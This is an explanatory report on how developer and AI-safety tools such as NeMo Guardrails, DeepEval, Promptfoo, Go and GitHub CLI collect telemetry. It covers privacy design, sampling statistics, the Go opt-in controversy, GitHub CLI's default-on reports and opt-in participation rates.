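Two widely used tools for testing AI systems send different combinations of data. DeepEval, made by Confident AI, scores a model's answers on measures that the user picks. Confident AI's *Data Privacy* explains that DeepEval sends the names of these measures to PostHog, an analytics company, along with a random identifier and the user's public IP address (which identifies an internet connection). Confident AI uses the address for rough regional statistics. It describes the identifier as anonymous but does not explain how long the identifier lasts.

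Promptfoo tests prompts and can deliberately attack a model to look for weaknesses (red teaming). According to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, the tool reports which commands people run and which types of test they use. If the user's local settings contain account details, the reports also include the user's ID and email address. For red teaming, Promptfoo's *Data handling* lists the types of attack among the data reported, but not their content. Promptfoo could therefore learn that a named engineer is testing a product for a particular weakness. Email addresses also let a tool's developer warn the people affected by a serious fault. NVIDIA chose anonymous reports, so it cannot use them to do this.

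| | NeMo Guardrails | DeepEval | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Version, active features, number of checks | Start and end of evaluations, names of measures, storage type | Commands, types of test and attack |
| Identity | Session number, new for each run | Random identifier and public IP address | User ID and email address, if in the local settings |
| Messages and answers | Not in the reports | Not among the listed data | Not in the reports |
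| Failures | None | No crash reports | None listed |
| Default | On | On | On |
| Automated tests | No reports | No rule listed | Reports carry a label |

DeepEval may still give its developers a weak sign of failure. It reports both the start and the completion of an evaluation, so a version in which many evaluations start but few finish would stand out. People also interrupt evaluations on purpose, but the rate of interruptions should be similar across versions.

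These tools also send data to their makers outside of telemetry. Some of Promptfoo's red-teaming features send prompts to the company's servers, which generate the simulated attacks. These features have their own off switch, so a user who wants to keep everything local has to check both that setting and the telemetry setting. Under its privacy policy, Promptfoo can also use usage data to protect against fraud and abuse.

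### How operators can find failures themselves

The bank in the example can discover its timeouts without NVIDIA's help by switching on tracing. The trace of a long message will show a jailbreak check that stopped after two seconds, followed by an answer from the model. Because the traces stay with the bank, an engineer there can look up the message, subject to the bank's existing privacy rules for conversations.

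Tracing every request takes up storage, so some operators prefer metrics, which are running totals and averages. NVIDIA's *Metric Reference* lists counters for requests, errors and blocked messages. The error counter includes only errors that the software has not handled. A check that fails open has, in a sense, handled its error by ignoring it, so the bank's timeouts might never appear in that count. The number of blocked messages would drop, but that counter separates only input from output, so operators could not tell from it that the jailbreak check was the source.

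Operators also have to set these tools up. Metrics work only with IORails, which NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* describes as an early-release feature that users must switch on. If an operator enables metrics but does not connect a system to collect them, the library discards them without warning. NVIDIA's telemetry can help here because each report includes whether tracing is on. If most sessions with safety checks had tracing off, NVIDIA would know that many operators were poorly equipped to notice a failure, and it could make tracing easier to set up.

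A regular test would catch the bank's problem without recording customers' messages. Once an hour, the bank could send the library a long jailbreak that the check normally blocks, and raise an alarm if it got through. The test would take little compute, because the library's server can run the checks on a message without asking the model for an answer. It would also catch faults that nobody had thought to count. The bank would need several test messages of different lengths, and would have to replace any that stopped working after a legitimate change to the filter.

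An operator who finds a fault can then decide what to share. The bank could send NVIDIA the library version, the type of processor and the percentage of checks that timed out, without sending any messages. This report would be more useful than a counter, because the bank could also explain that its check runs without a GPU.

Operators of other safety tools are in a similar position. The non-profit ROOST reports in *Introducing Osprey V1.0* that Osprey, a system for detecting abuse on online platforms, handles more than 50 million events a day. Platforms such as Bluesky run it on their own infrastructure and keep control of the data, so they can study an incident in detail and choose what to tell others.

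The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of weaknesses in models. *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, by Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, describes a way to convert the findings of garak, an open-source scanner, into AVID reports. A user can run the scanner, see which attacks worked, and share the results in a standard format. The conversion is automatic, which matters because few engineers will write up a fault by hand once they have found a way around it.

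NVIDIA could do the same for broken checks. The library could keep its failure counts on the operator's machine, prepare a short report when they rise, and prompt the operator to read and send it. NVIDIA would receive fewer reports than from an automatic counter, and none from operators who ignore the request. But each report would come from someone who had agreed to share it and might be willing to answer questions.

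## Go: telemetry redesigned after objections

Go, an open-source programming language from Google, has the kind of failure counters that NeMo Guardrails lacks. Its developers count crashes on users' machines without a persistent identifier and publish the results. In February 2023, Russ Cox, then Go's technical lead, proposed telemetry that would be on by default. He changed it to opt-in 16 days later, after public objections.

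The telemetry covers the tools programmers use to write Go, such as the `go` command, the compiler and gopls, which provides code completions in text editors. It does not cover the programs people write in Go.

Cox wanted telemetry because users don't report every fault. *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023) gives an example from 2020, when a change to the macOS version of Go made the `go` command treat ready-made parts of the language as out of date and rebuild them. Rebuilding them often required Xcode, Apple's large package of developer tools. macOS displayed a box explaining how to install Xcode, users accepted it as normal, and nobody reported the fault in three years. Go's own tests missed it because they ran in the same altered environment that had caused it, and the team found it in late 2022 while looking into something else. A counter for rebuilt parts would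 have shown a rate of 100% on every Mac. A guardrail that fails open can also go unnoticed because users don't report it.

Surveys don't work well for learning about rarely used features, according to Cox, because a question about one wastes the time of the 99% who don't use it. The Go team once planned to remove a build option it considered broken, and learned only from the test release that at least a few people relied on it.

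### From a local counter to a published report

*The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (2023) explains Cox's design, which starts with counters in a file on the user's machine. The file records each counter's name and its total for one week, but not when each event happened. For example, to measure how often Go rebuilds parts it should have kept, the `go` command would sort each build into one of 11 ranges, from 0% to just under 100%, and add one to that range's counter.

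A Mac user attached one of these weekly summaries to a gopls bug report. It showed that during one week in December 2023, Neovim started gopls 13 times and VS Code, another text editor, started it once. The user was reporting a crash in gopls's telemetry code, so code meant to help developers find failures can also cause them.

Most counters never leave the machine. A developer who wants data must propose a chart in public, and the server works out which counters the chart needs. Each approved counter is listed by its full name, without wildcards. Cox gave the example of a developer who carelessly counts every package that users' programs import, including private packages with revealing names. Those names would stay on the user's machine, because nobody could have put them on the list in advance. Under the current rules in the Go team's *Go Telemetry* documentation, a new chart must serve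 a specific purpose and carry no sensitive user information, and a member of the Go team approves or rejects it.

In the 2023 design, the software picks a random number between 0 and 1 at the end of the week. If the number is 0.1 or higher, it stops without sending a report. Otherwise it downloads the list, which gives a sampling rate for each counter, and sends the counters whose rate is at least as high as the number. A machine that picked 0.05 would send a counter with a rate of 10% but not one with a rate of 1%. The Mac user's summary contained the number 0.856, so under these rules the machine would have sent nothing from that week.

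The report has no persistent identifier, or even a temporary one like vLLM's, and nothing in it links one week's report to the next. The server receives the sender's network address but does not store it with the report, and a company can hide its machines' addresses by sending reports through its own relay.

A report contains only text the server already knows, such as the names of approved counters, version numbers and the names of functions in official releases. If a company adds a function to its own copy of the compiler, the function's name stays private. Microsoft's .NET tools, by contrast, reported full file paths, and Microsoft told developers not to build the software in folders with revealing names. Cox argued that users should never have to take such precautions. Go's rule would also stop TensorRT LLM from reporting the name of a company's secret model design.

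The Go team publishes the charts and the data behind them. Cox planned to release every raw report so that Go's maintainers would have no private advantage, but the current site instead offers files that merge the counters from each day's uploads. This is still much more open than vLLM, which promises the public only a subset of its data. Each machine also keeps a copy of what it has sent.

In Cox's design, no machine sends anything until at least a week after installation, which gives users time to look at the counters and switch them off. vLLM and NeMo Guardrails send their first report as soon as they start. Because of the delay, machines that exist for only a few hours, such as the temporary containers companies use to build software, never send a report. Companies often run inference engines and guardrails in short-lived containers too, so an AI tool with the same rule could miss many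 of its installations.

The design can detect failures but not misuse, because someone who writes malware in Go adds to the same counters as someone who writes a payroll system. Cox considered cryptographic systems such as Prio, which splits each report between two servers, but decided against them because they are hard to explain and Go was not collecting anything sensitive enough to need them.

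### Why 16,000 reports are enough

Suppose the Go team wants to know what share of installations use a certain feature. It collects reports from n random machines and calculates the share among them. If the true share is p, this estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In 99 samples out of 100, the estimate falls within 2.576 standard deviations of p.

The team doesn't know p in advance, so it assumes the worst case. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. For a margin of error of one percentage point, the team needs

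2.576 × √(0.25/n) = 0.01

and therefore

n = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600.

Cox calculated a more exact figure of 16,588 reports in *The Magic of Sampling, and its Limitations* (2023) and rounded it to 16,000 in his proposal. A project that can accept a larger margin of error needs fewer reports, with 4,147 enough for two percentage points and 664 for five.

The number of reports needed does not depend on the total number of installations. Sixteen thousand random reports are as informative about a billion machines as about a million, so each machine can report less often as more machines take part.

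| Machines taking part | Chance that a machine reports in a given week | Reports per machine per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | Fewer than 1 |
| 100,000 | 16% | About 8 |
| 16,000 | 100% | 52 |

Cox expected numbers like those in the first row if telemetry was on by default, and hoped for numbers like those in the second if users had to opt in. Each participant would therefore have to report ten times as often under opt-in. Most open safety tools have fewer than a million installations, so their developers would have to either collect weekly reports from everyone or accept a wider margin of error.

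### The case for default-on, and the objections

Cox announced the proposal on 8 February 2023 and defended having telemetry on by default the same day. In *Go and telemetry*, on the developers' mailing list, Cox (2023) argued that most people never change their settings, so an opt-in system would collect data mainly from experts. He also thought that companies use the consent box as an excuse to collect far more than they need, whereas a system that is on by default has to be modest enough that hardly anyone will want to turn it off. His test was whether the vast majority of users would agree with the default if he spent half an hour explaining it to them.

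The first refusal came 31 minutes after the announcement. A parallel discussion on GitHub, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, had 506 comments when Cox locked it two days later.

Many objectors did not dispute the privacy engineering. One wrote that what happened on the user's own computer was "not, by default, ever any of your business", however useful or lawful the collection might be. Better engineering cannot answer this objection, because it concerns who decides whether data is collected. Others distrusted Google in particular, and some doubted that telemetry without prior consent complied with European data-protection law.

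Companies had a more practical problem. U Cirello, who had no personal objection, explained on the mailing list that compliance departments want data sharing to be impossible, and that an employee can forget to turn telemetry off. Cox replied that a company could check the setting with one command or distribute a copy of Go with telemetry already off. That would satisfy a company that controls its employees' machines, but not one where programmers install their own tools.

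A few objections were about data quality. One commenter asked what would stop people from sending garbage. Cox's privacy rules make fake reports harder to deal with, since the team cannot pick out those from a single sender if it stores neither an identifier nor an address. A developer named Stephen pointed out that some people install Go only to build his program three or four times a year, so the system would rarely sample them. Cox answered that telemetry would never be the only input to a decision.

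Several people suggested compromises. The tools could remind users about telemetry until they chose a setting, or users could agree to send data until a fixed date.

### The change to opt-in

On 24 February, Cox announced that telemetry would be opt-in and gave his reasons in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023). Several people had told him they would happily turn telemetry on themselves but would turn it off if it were on by default. Others worried that if a company was known to be the only user of an obscure configuration, anyone could find its reports in the public data and see which other features it used. Cox could not think of a way to exploit this but did not want to dismiss the concern.

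He also worried that developers who collected far more data might cite Go to justify their own defaults. He had designed the system as a model for open-source software in general, and many commenters had already equated his proposal with .NET's telemetry, although he had explained the differences at length.

Cox said the drawbacks of opt-in telemetry were that each participant would have to report more often and the team would have to keep asking people to join. He hoped that 10% of users would opt in and would have been "thrilled" with 20%, though he had heard of rates as low as a few percent. One person proposed that since users would now be consenting, Go should collect much more, including the details of every command and the user's location. Cox refused because the team did not need the information and he would be embarrassed to defend collecting it.

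Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography specialist who had supported the original plan, made the main case against the change on the mailing list. He thought that critics had shouted the team into a "dramatically less useful and marginally more invasive design". He had found no argument for treating such weekly totals as personal data, and he thought most of the critics he talked to were attacking something Cox had not proposed. In his view, users trust a tool's developers to settle hard questions for them, and developers fail in that duty when they pass the questions back. He also no longer knew how to answer people who asked why the system was off by default if it was so safe.

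Cox replied on 6 March that users should decide for themselves whether to take part in data collection, even if a system is perfectly safe. He added that the shouting had little influence on him, and that quiet comments and private emails from long-time contributors had far more. Another developer, Josh Bleecher Snyder, suggested letting a random selection of Go users comment on future controversies, which would apply Cox's sampling method to those debates.

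Valsorda was right that making telemetry opt-in would weaken the data, as the participation figures later showed. But his argument depends on users trusting the developers, and many people in this dispute did not trust Google. Opt-in telemetry works without that trust. An AI company that publishes a guardrail is likely to face the same suspicion, no matter how little data its telemetry collects.

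### The slippery slope

Some people opposed any telemetry because harmless collection could lead to harmful collection. A GitHub commenter who trusted the current Go team made the most careful version of this argument. The commenter argued that users don't have to keep up with a privacy policy if a program never contacts a server. Once it does, the policy can change, and future developers may care less about privacy.

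Cox replied that anyone adding bad telemetry to Go would have to take the same steps whether or not good telemetry already existed. They would have to change the source code, get the change accepted and wait for the next release. The protection in both cases is that Go is open source and people can watch its development.

This addresses the fear of a secret change better than the fear of a gradual one. Under Cox's design, developers can add counters for local use with an ordinary code review, and the team can later start collecting them by changing the approved list, without a new release. That change goes through public review, so an attentive outsider could object, but most users are not watching. Cox had also accepted a slippery-slope argument himself when he worried that Go's default would encourage less careful projects. Opt-in doesn't remove the risk, but it limits any later expansion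 to people who agreed to send some data.

### From 100 participants to 1,800

Cox's proposal *all: add opt-in transparent telemetry to Go toolchain* (2023) met little opposition, and the Go team accepted it in April. Cox expected even "tens of thousands" of users to provide useful data. The first version appeared in gopls in October 2023, and around 100 people turned on uploading, according to the Go team's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024). Almost none of them used Windows.

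The team then added a prompt to its extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor. By September 2024 the prompt had reached 5% of the extension's users, and about 1,800 participants were reporting each week. The team attributes an early jump in participation to the extension's nightly test version, where it had prompted everyone. If participation kept growing in proportion to the share of users prompted, the team would have to prompt about 44% of the extension's users to reach 16,000 weekly participants.

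The Go team added telemetry to the main Go tools in version 1.23, which its *Go 1.23 is released* (2024) announced on 13 August. The tools now count events locally by default. Users can run `go telemetry on` to start uploading the counts or `go telemetry off` to stop the local counting. Soon after the release, DevClass' *Go 1.23 released with telemetry uploaded to Google* reported that, in the public charts for the previous seven days, the `go` command had run 21 times on Linux, 14 times on macOS, and once each on Windows and FreeBSD.

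Because so few users have volunteered, the software does not yet skip reports at random. According to the documentation, it will start to do so once enough users have joined. Until then, participants report about once a week, more than 50 times as often as Cox had planned for a system with a million machines.

The Go team can't tell how many people refuse telemetry when prompted. According to its public source code (Go team, 2023), the prompt has two buttons, "Yes, I'd like to help." and "No, thanks." When somebody clicks no, gopls records this in a counter that stays on the machine unless the person later turns on telemetry in some other way. Gopls waits a week before first showing the prompt, tries at most five times if the user ignores it, and doesn't show it again after a no.

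### Faults that users had not reported

Gopls contains many checks for situations its developers believe are impossible. When a check fails, gopls usually keeps running, but it adds one to a counter and records the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the problem. The stack lists only functions and line numbers in Go's own tools, not the user's code. In the public request for this counter, under *x/tools/gopls*, the developers rejected two alternatives, letting gopls crash and asking users to report the problem, because neither was "ideal or scalable".

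The counter revealed its first bug when only about 100 people were taking part. After the VS Code prompt, the team discovered that gopls was reaching many of the "impossible" situations, and the call stack often gave enough context to reproduce and fix the fault. Many of the faults affected users, for example by causing missing cross-references or slightly wrong suggestions. The team thinks most of them would otherwise have stayed hidden, because users might be only mildly annoyed or assume that gopls was meant to behave that way.

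A second counter records crashes. A program that has crashed can't write its own report, so a separate watchdog process detects the crash and saves the call stack. The feature found two bugs even though, at release, it worked only for the handful of participants who had built gopls with an unfinished version of Go 1.23.

NVIDIA could use the same method in NeMo Guardrails for replies that the content-safety check cannot interpret. The developer only has to mark the place where something would look wrong and doesn't have to predict the cause.

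The more participants there are, the rarer the faults the team can expect to see. If a fault affects 0.1% of machines, each randomly chosen machine has a 99.9% chance of being free of it. The chance that all 1,800 are free of it is 0.999 to the power of 1,800, or about 17%, so the team has about an 83% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The table shows the results of this calculation and the margin-of-error formula for three sample sizes.

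| Random machines reporting | Margin of error at 99% confidence | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (first volunteers) | 13 points | 10% |
| 1,800 (September 2024) | 3 points | 83% |
| 16,000 (the target) | 1 point | Almost 100% |

These figures are too optimistic for Go because its participants were not a random sample. They included too many VS Code users, especially those who liked to try unfinished versions. The team chose at random which VS Code users to ask, but those who agreed may differ from those who declined. If a fault affects only Windows machines and no Windows users take part, the chance of seeing it is zero. The chance of seeing a fault in a new release may be higher than in the table, because people who try unfinished software run into such faults first.

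Cox gives an example of how much a skewed selection can distort an estimate. Nine large bags contain 500 sweets each, and a small bag contains 37, nine of which have a face printed on them. Someone who picks a bag at random and then a sweet from it will estimate that 2.4% of the sweets have faces, when the true figure is 0.2%.

In his formal proposal, Cox suggested comparing the participants with respondents to Go's annual survey and reweighting the data as pollsters do. If Windows users sent 2% of the reports but made up 20% of the survey respondents, each of their reports would count ten times. This can correct for a group that sends too few reports, but not for one that sends none. Cox also argued that if 10,000 machines that send reports all work properly, a problem is very unlikely to affect even 5% of all machines, but this is true only if those machines resemble the rest.

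A skewed sample matters much less once a fault appears in the data, because a single crash report is enough to show that the fault exists. Almost any sample would have exposed the Xcode problem, because it affected every Mac.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 the team had fixed many crashes but could not explain a remaining group, because the code just before each crash appeared to rule it out. findleyr (2025) collected these crashes in *x/tools/gopls*, and a colleague, adonovan, noticed that all but one came from version 0.17 of gopls on Linux. About 22% of gopls users use Linux. If the seven Linux entries he listed had come from seven random users, the chance that all seven used Linux would be about 1 in 40,000, which strongly suggests a Linux-specific bug.

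But the entries may not have come from seven users. As adonovan acknowledged, one person with a faulty computer could have sent them all, although he thought this unlikely because they covered three combinations of software versions. A persistent identifier would have shown whether they came from the same computer, but Go's developers left it out to protect participants' privacy. For most bugs they lose little, because they can examine the code named in the call stack however many machines crashed.

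The team has been slower to correct the skew towards VS Code. hyangah (2024), in *x/tools/gopls*, set out a plan to move the prompt into gopls so it could reach users of every editor. By February 2025 the team had postponed the work twice. In the August 2026 version of the prompt's code, gopls selects only 1% of users for the prompt.

The system was still running in November 2026, with uploading still off by default. The charts for 5 to 11 November on the Go team's *Go Telemetry* website cover the main tools, a debugger and the VS Code extension, among others. They show which build options people use and which versions of macOS they run Go on, both of which Cox had wanted to know in 2023 when deciding what to stop supporting. Newer charts count how often people use gopls through MCP, a standard that lets AI assistants call other programs, but don't show what the assistants write.

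## GitHub CLI: telemetry on by default, and the objections

GitHub CLI, or `gh`, is the official command-line program for GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss code. It lets people report bugs, review proposed changes and manage automated jobs by typing commands. In April 2026, version 2.91.0 began sending usage reports unless the user turned them off. Go's developers had chosen the opposite default three years earlier, when they made their telemetry opt-in.

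GitHub said in its announcement that it wanted to see how people use features in practice. If hardly anyone uses a new command, for example, the developers will redesign it or make it easier to find. GitHub also wants the data because AI agents increasingly run the tool, according to its documentation. A coding agent can use `gh` to propose a change or read the results of a failed test, and agents don't answer user surveys. GitHub has since adapted the tool for agents. According to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a September version prints a command's full instructions when an agent misuses the command.

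### What one command sends

GitHub's documentation includes sample telemetry from a command that installs a skill, a set of instructions an AI agent can load for a particular task. The command produced two reports, one about the command itself and one about the skill.

| Subject | Values in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Command | gh skill install | What the user ran |
| Options | agent, scope | Names of the options, without their values |
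| Machine | darwin, arm64 | A Mac with an Apple processor |
| Version and time | 2.91.0, 24 April 2026, to the millisecond | When the command ran |
| Setting | Interactive terminal, no automated system, agent field blank | Probably a person at a keyboard |
| Identifiers | A device number and an invocation number | Link reports from one machine and from one command |
| Skill | git-commit, from a public GitHub collection, for GitHub Copilot | Which skill the user installed, and for which agent |

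Leaving out option values protects users, since a value could be the name of a secret project. GitHub includes the skill's name and owner only if the skill comes from a public repository.

The sample has no field for errors, so it would show that a command was popular but not that it had crashed. If a public skill turned out to contain malicious instructions, GitHub could use the skill report to count the machines that had installed it. It could not do this for a skill that an attacker distributed through a private repository.

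### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

Data is pseudonymous if a made-up label replaces a person's name but still links that person's records. It is anonymous if nobody can reasonably link it to a person.

GitHub's first page on the telemetry shows a sample report from 16 April 2026 about a command that lists archived repositories. GitHub's sample from 24 April records the installation of a skill. It has a different invocation number but the same device number, so anyone with both reports can tell that one machine sent them. Someone with a year of reports could work out the owner's usual working hours and holidays without knowing the owner's name. vLLM and NeMo Guardrails avoid this by generating a new number for each run, and Go's reports have no identifier.

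GitHub may also be able to find the user's name. Most `gh` commands contact GitHub's main service using the user's account, and the same machine sends the telemetry report at about the same time. GitHub could in principle match the two by time and network address, though it has not said that it does. An outsider who obtained only the telemetry would find it much harder to identify the user. How well a pseudonym protects someone therefore depends on what other data the recipient has.

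The first page called the telemetry "pseudoanonymous", which is not a standard term. GitHub later changed the word to "pseudonymous".

The device number lets GitHub count users, which Hugging Face can't do with TRL's reports. A number that changed every week would serve the same purpose and make it much harder to track anyone for a year.

### How to inspect the reports and turn them off

Setting the environment variable `GH_TELEMETRY` to `log` makes `gh` print each report on the screen instead of sending it. This is better than vLLM's local file, which users usually first see after a report has been sent. But the log shows only the report for the command the user has just run, and other commands can add other fields.

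A user can stop the reports by setting GH_TELEMETRY to "false", setting DO_NOT_TRACK to "true", or running `gh config set telemetry disabled`. These settings don't apply to extensions, which may have their own telemetry, or to GitHub's separate Copilot CLI.

GitHub excludes from telemetry people who use the tool with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. In September, version 2.100.0 fixed a bug that had left telemetry on for some requests to these servers.

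### Nobody asked the users first

nuclearplayer, in *Github CLI now has telemetry spyware built in*, complained on the social network Mastodon that GitHub was "shifting the burden onto users" by making them opt out. Darrel Miller, a Microsoft employee who was not speaking for the tool's maintainers, gave the fullest defence. Websites log every request, he argued, so why should different rules apply to a program on the user's machine? Users can at least read the code of an open-source program to see what it sends, which they can't do with a website.

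Another participant replied that GitHub owns its website but not the user's computer. Miller's argument is a good reason to think the reports add little to what GitHub already knows, but it does not explain why GitHub couldn't ask for permission. The likely reason is that most people would not have agreed, as Go's figures suggest. The same objection came up in the Go dispute, where opt-in was "by far the most common suggestion", according to *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*. It came up again in 2024, when Mozilla switched on advertising measurement in Firefox.

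Programmers on the forum Hacker News asked why GitHub needed telemetry when nearly every `gh` command already contacts its servers. Server logs would record much of what people do, but not necessarily which options they typed or whether an agent ran the command. The logs would also miss commands that run only on the user's machine. Still, GitHub has a weaker case for telemetry than the developer of an open guardrail, who has no server logs.

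### Scripts and agents don't read notices

`gh` often runs inside automated scripts that test or publish software. Nobody watches these scripts closely, so a notice in the release notes or on a blog may never reach the person responsible for them.

One Hacker News commenter warned that the reports could break scripts on networks that block outgoing connections. This problem seems unlikely to be widespread, since most `gh` commands need a connection to GitHub anyway, and another commenter pointed out that a separate background process sends the reports. On Windows, telemetry made a console window flash on the screen until version 2.93.0 fixed it.

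GitHub's best answer is that an administrator can turn off telemetry for all of a company's scripts with one environment variable, but this only helps administrators who know about the change. TRL and NeMo Guardrails go further by sending nothing from automated test systems they recognise, whereas `gh` sends a report and labels it as automated. GitHub could not easily exclude all automated use, because agents are one of the things it wants to study. But as agents use `gh` more, fewer people see any notice. Someone who asks a coding agent to publish a change may not know that `gh` is installed, let alone that it sends reports.

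### Incomplete documentation

According to Masiero's *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection*, GitHub first disclosed the telemetry in its release notes and documentation, and only later on its blog. Techzine, citing The Register, added that GitHub had no complete list of the data it might collect.

The first sample supports this complaint. It lacks the two fields that identify automated systems, although the release notes for the same version, reproduced in Adaptiva's *GitHub CLI x86 Version 2.102.0*, mention recording that information. Neither sample includes the sampling rate field mentioned in the next version's notes. GitHub's documentation now warns that some commands send additional data but does not list all of it.

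GitHub can reply that the code is public and that the log mode shows every field for a given command. A programmer could compile a full list of fields from the code in an afternoon, but most users won't, and a company's privacy officer may not be able to. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails lists every field in a table. GitHub could fix this problem by publishing a similar table, without changing what it collects.

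### Distrust of Microsoft

Some critics would have objected to almost any telemetry from a Microsoft company. One contributor to the forum thread *github has turned telemetry collection on by default for its CLI utilities* had cut ties with GitHub as far as possible when Microsoft announced it was buying the site. GitHub had also recently given people a new reason for suspicion. Masiero reported that a change in its terms that same month let it train AI models on how people use the individual versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out.

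Miller replied that Microsoft takes great care not to log anything that directly identifies users, and that he had seen projects delayed while staff removed the name of a single item from the logs. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. They can use the public code to verify what leaves their machines, but not to find out who reads the data afterwards, how long GitHub keeps it or what GitHub combines it with.

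Go's developers dealt with similar distrust of Google by publishing the data they collect. GitHub sends its data to an internal analytics system and has not promised to publish any of it. Even aggregated charts would let users compare what GitHub collects with how it uses the results.

### Later expansion

Several Hacker News commenters expected GitHub to collect more over time, and one advised people to check their settings after every update. GitHub did add to the telemetry over the next six months.

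| Version | Date in 2026 | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.93.0 | 27 May | Reports on every use of the `gh copilot` command, rather than a sample; whether accessibility features are on |
| 2.100.0 | 3 September | Number of files attached |
| 2.101.0 | 15 September | Number of attachment operations |
| 2.103.0 | 21 October | Events when users sign in or renew their credentials |

The release notes up to version 2.103.3, from 26 October, list no change to the default. Most of these additions are minor, and GitHub listed them all in public notes, but it put the two May changes under "Docs & Chores", between spelling corrections and routine maintenance, where few users would look.

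The accessibility setting is the most sensitive addition. Someone who turns on features for screen readers may be blind, and both of GitHub's samples attach the device number to every report. GitHub has a good reason to want this data, since it needs to know whether the features work for the people who rely on them. But GitHub could count how often people use the features without recording a device number, which would reveal much less about each person.

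GitHub's best reply is the one Cox gave for Go, that anyone can watch changes to public code. As with Go, this addresses the fear of secret changes better than the fear of gradual ones, because GitHub did not ask users in May whether they accepted more telemetry than they had in April. People who had already opted out are better protected, as long as GitHub applies their choice to new data too.

### GitLab in 2019 and Audacity in 2021

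Two earlier disputes over telemetry ended with the software's makers backing down. In October 2019, GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, emailed its users about new tracking on its website and in the paid versions that customers run on their own servers. Scripts in its web pages would record what people did and might send the data to an outside analytics company. Website users would have to accept new terms to keep using the site or its API.

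Many customers run GitLab on their own servers to keep their data in-house, and they objected to sending it to a third party. Requiring users to accept new terms also threatened to interrupt automated jobs. GitLab withdrew the plan the next day. Its chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, apologised for not involving users in the decision, and the company promised not to send usage data to an outside analytics service. It continued to collect the weekly usage totals that customers' servers already sent by default.

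Audacity is a free program for recording and editing sound. In May 2021, just after Muse Group took it over, its developers proposed collecting data on errors and on which effects and file formats people used. The telemetry would have been opt-in but would have gone through Google and the Russian company Yandex. Users objected to both companies and distrusted the new owner's motives.

Within about ten days, Muse Group dropped the usage telemetry. It kept a check for new versions, which users could turn off, and error reports, which users could choose to send. It also decided to run the servers itself rather than use Google or Yandex. A new privacy notice that July drew more protests, and the company rewrote it.

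| | GitLab, 2019 | Audacity, 2021 | GitHub CLI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Individual behaviour in web pages | Features used and errors | Commands, options and device number |
| Default | On | Off | On |
| Recipient | GitLab and possibly an outside company | Google and Yandex | GitHub |
| Announcement | Email with compulsory new terms | Public code proposal | Release notes, then a blog post |
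| Result | Withdrawn | Usage telemetry withdrawn, error reports kept | Kept and expanded |

Default-on telemetry and its quiet announcement were probably the main triggers only in GitHub's case. GitLab's users seem to have objected more to the outside recipient and the compulsory terms, since the company kept its older default-on totals without a comparable revolt. Audacity's users objected to the recipients and the new owner even though the telemetry would have been opt-in. Making telemetry opt-in is therefore not enough to prevent a dispute if people distrust whoever receives the data. A small team that publishes a guardrail could have the same problem if it sent its reports through a large analytics company to save work.

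### Loud objections and lost users

ingve's *GitHub CLI now collects pseudoanonymous telemetry*, a link to GitHub's page posted on Hacker News, had 258 points after four hours. That is a measure of attention, and many commenters in the discussion defended telemetry. Others urged people to leave GitHub, but a call to leave does not show that anyone left. Audacity's critics started modified versions of the program, such as Tenacity, and the existence of these versions doesn't show how many people switched either.

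GitHub's telemetry can't distinguish users who opt out from users who stop using the tool, because both disappear from the reports. Server logs would be more informative because they still record requests from people who have turned telemetry off. GitHub could compare the number of active accounts before and after version 2.91.0, although growing use by agents might hide a loss of human users.

Some people may keep using `gh` but stop updating it. One Hacker News user asked for the last version without telemetry so they could stay on it. Between May and September 2026, GitHub fixed 11 security vulnerabilities in `gh`. Some were in newer features and would not affect an old version, but anyone who never updates will miss the fixes for the rest. Turning telemetry off is much safer than avoiding updates. The risk is worse for an open safety tool, because a user who stays on an old version to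 avoid telemetry also keeps its broken checks.

Some Linux distributions disable the telemetry in their own packages, so their users never have to decide. Arch Linux turned it off in its package of version 2.91.0, Masiero reported, and Gentoo (2026) applies a patch to do the same. GitHub will therefore receive few reports from users of these systems, even though some might have been willing to take part.

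## How many users take part: opt-in and opt-out compared

A participation rate is the number of installations that send reports divided by the number that exist. Developers know the first number, but for open software they usually have to guess the second because nobody has to register a copy. Good figures are therefore scarce, and those available depend heavily on how the project asked users to take part.

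### Figures from Linux and smart-home projects

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, asks users to opt in to sharing data. In version 18.04, a screen at first login offered to send details of the machine's hardware and settings to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and let the user preview the data. Ubuntu's *A first look at desktop metrics* reported an "opt in rate" of 67%. Canonical could count refusals as well as acceptances because machines whose owners declined sent a simple opt-out flag, as Ubuntu later explained. Neither count includes machines that never went online.

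This was only loosely "opt-in". TechRadar's *Two-thirds of Ubuntu users are happy to give up data* pointed out that sharing was on by default, so anyone who clicked through the screen without reading it sent the data. The 67% includes people who agreed and people who didn't notice, in unknown proportions. Ubuntu did at least ask new users, which vLLM does not do.

Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling lights, heating and other devices at home, introduced opt-in reports in April 2021. It asks new users during setup but did not prompt existing ones. Home Assistant's *100,000 installations in analytics!* (2021) estimated that there were four to five times as many installations as had opted in, a rate of 20% to 25%. By August 2026, 661,006 installations were reporting, and Home Assistant put the rate at less than a quarter. Both rates depend on a guess about the total number of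 installations. The rate may be much higher among new users, who are asked during setup.

Home Assistant has reported that 78.79% of installations (373,291 of 473,805) chose to share usage statistics. The total appears to include only installations that already send basic data, so the figure shows that people who agree to share something will usually share more, not that most users take part.

Debian, another version of Linux, runs a "popularity contest" in which volunteers' machines send a weekly list of installed packages and when each was last used. Linux Journal's *Popcon* describes a prompt about it in Debian's installer. Debian counted 297,497 reports in November 2026 but doesn't give the total number of Debian machines, so the share of machines that take part can't be calculated from its figures.

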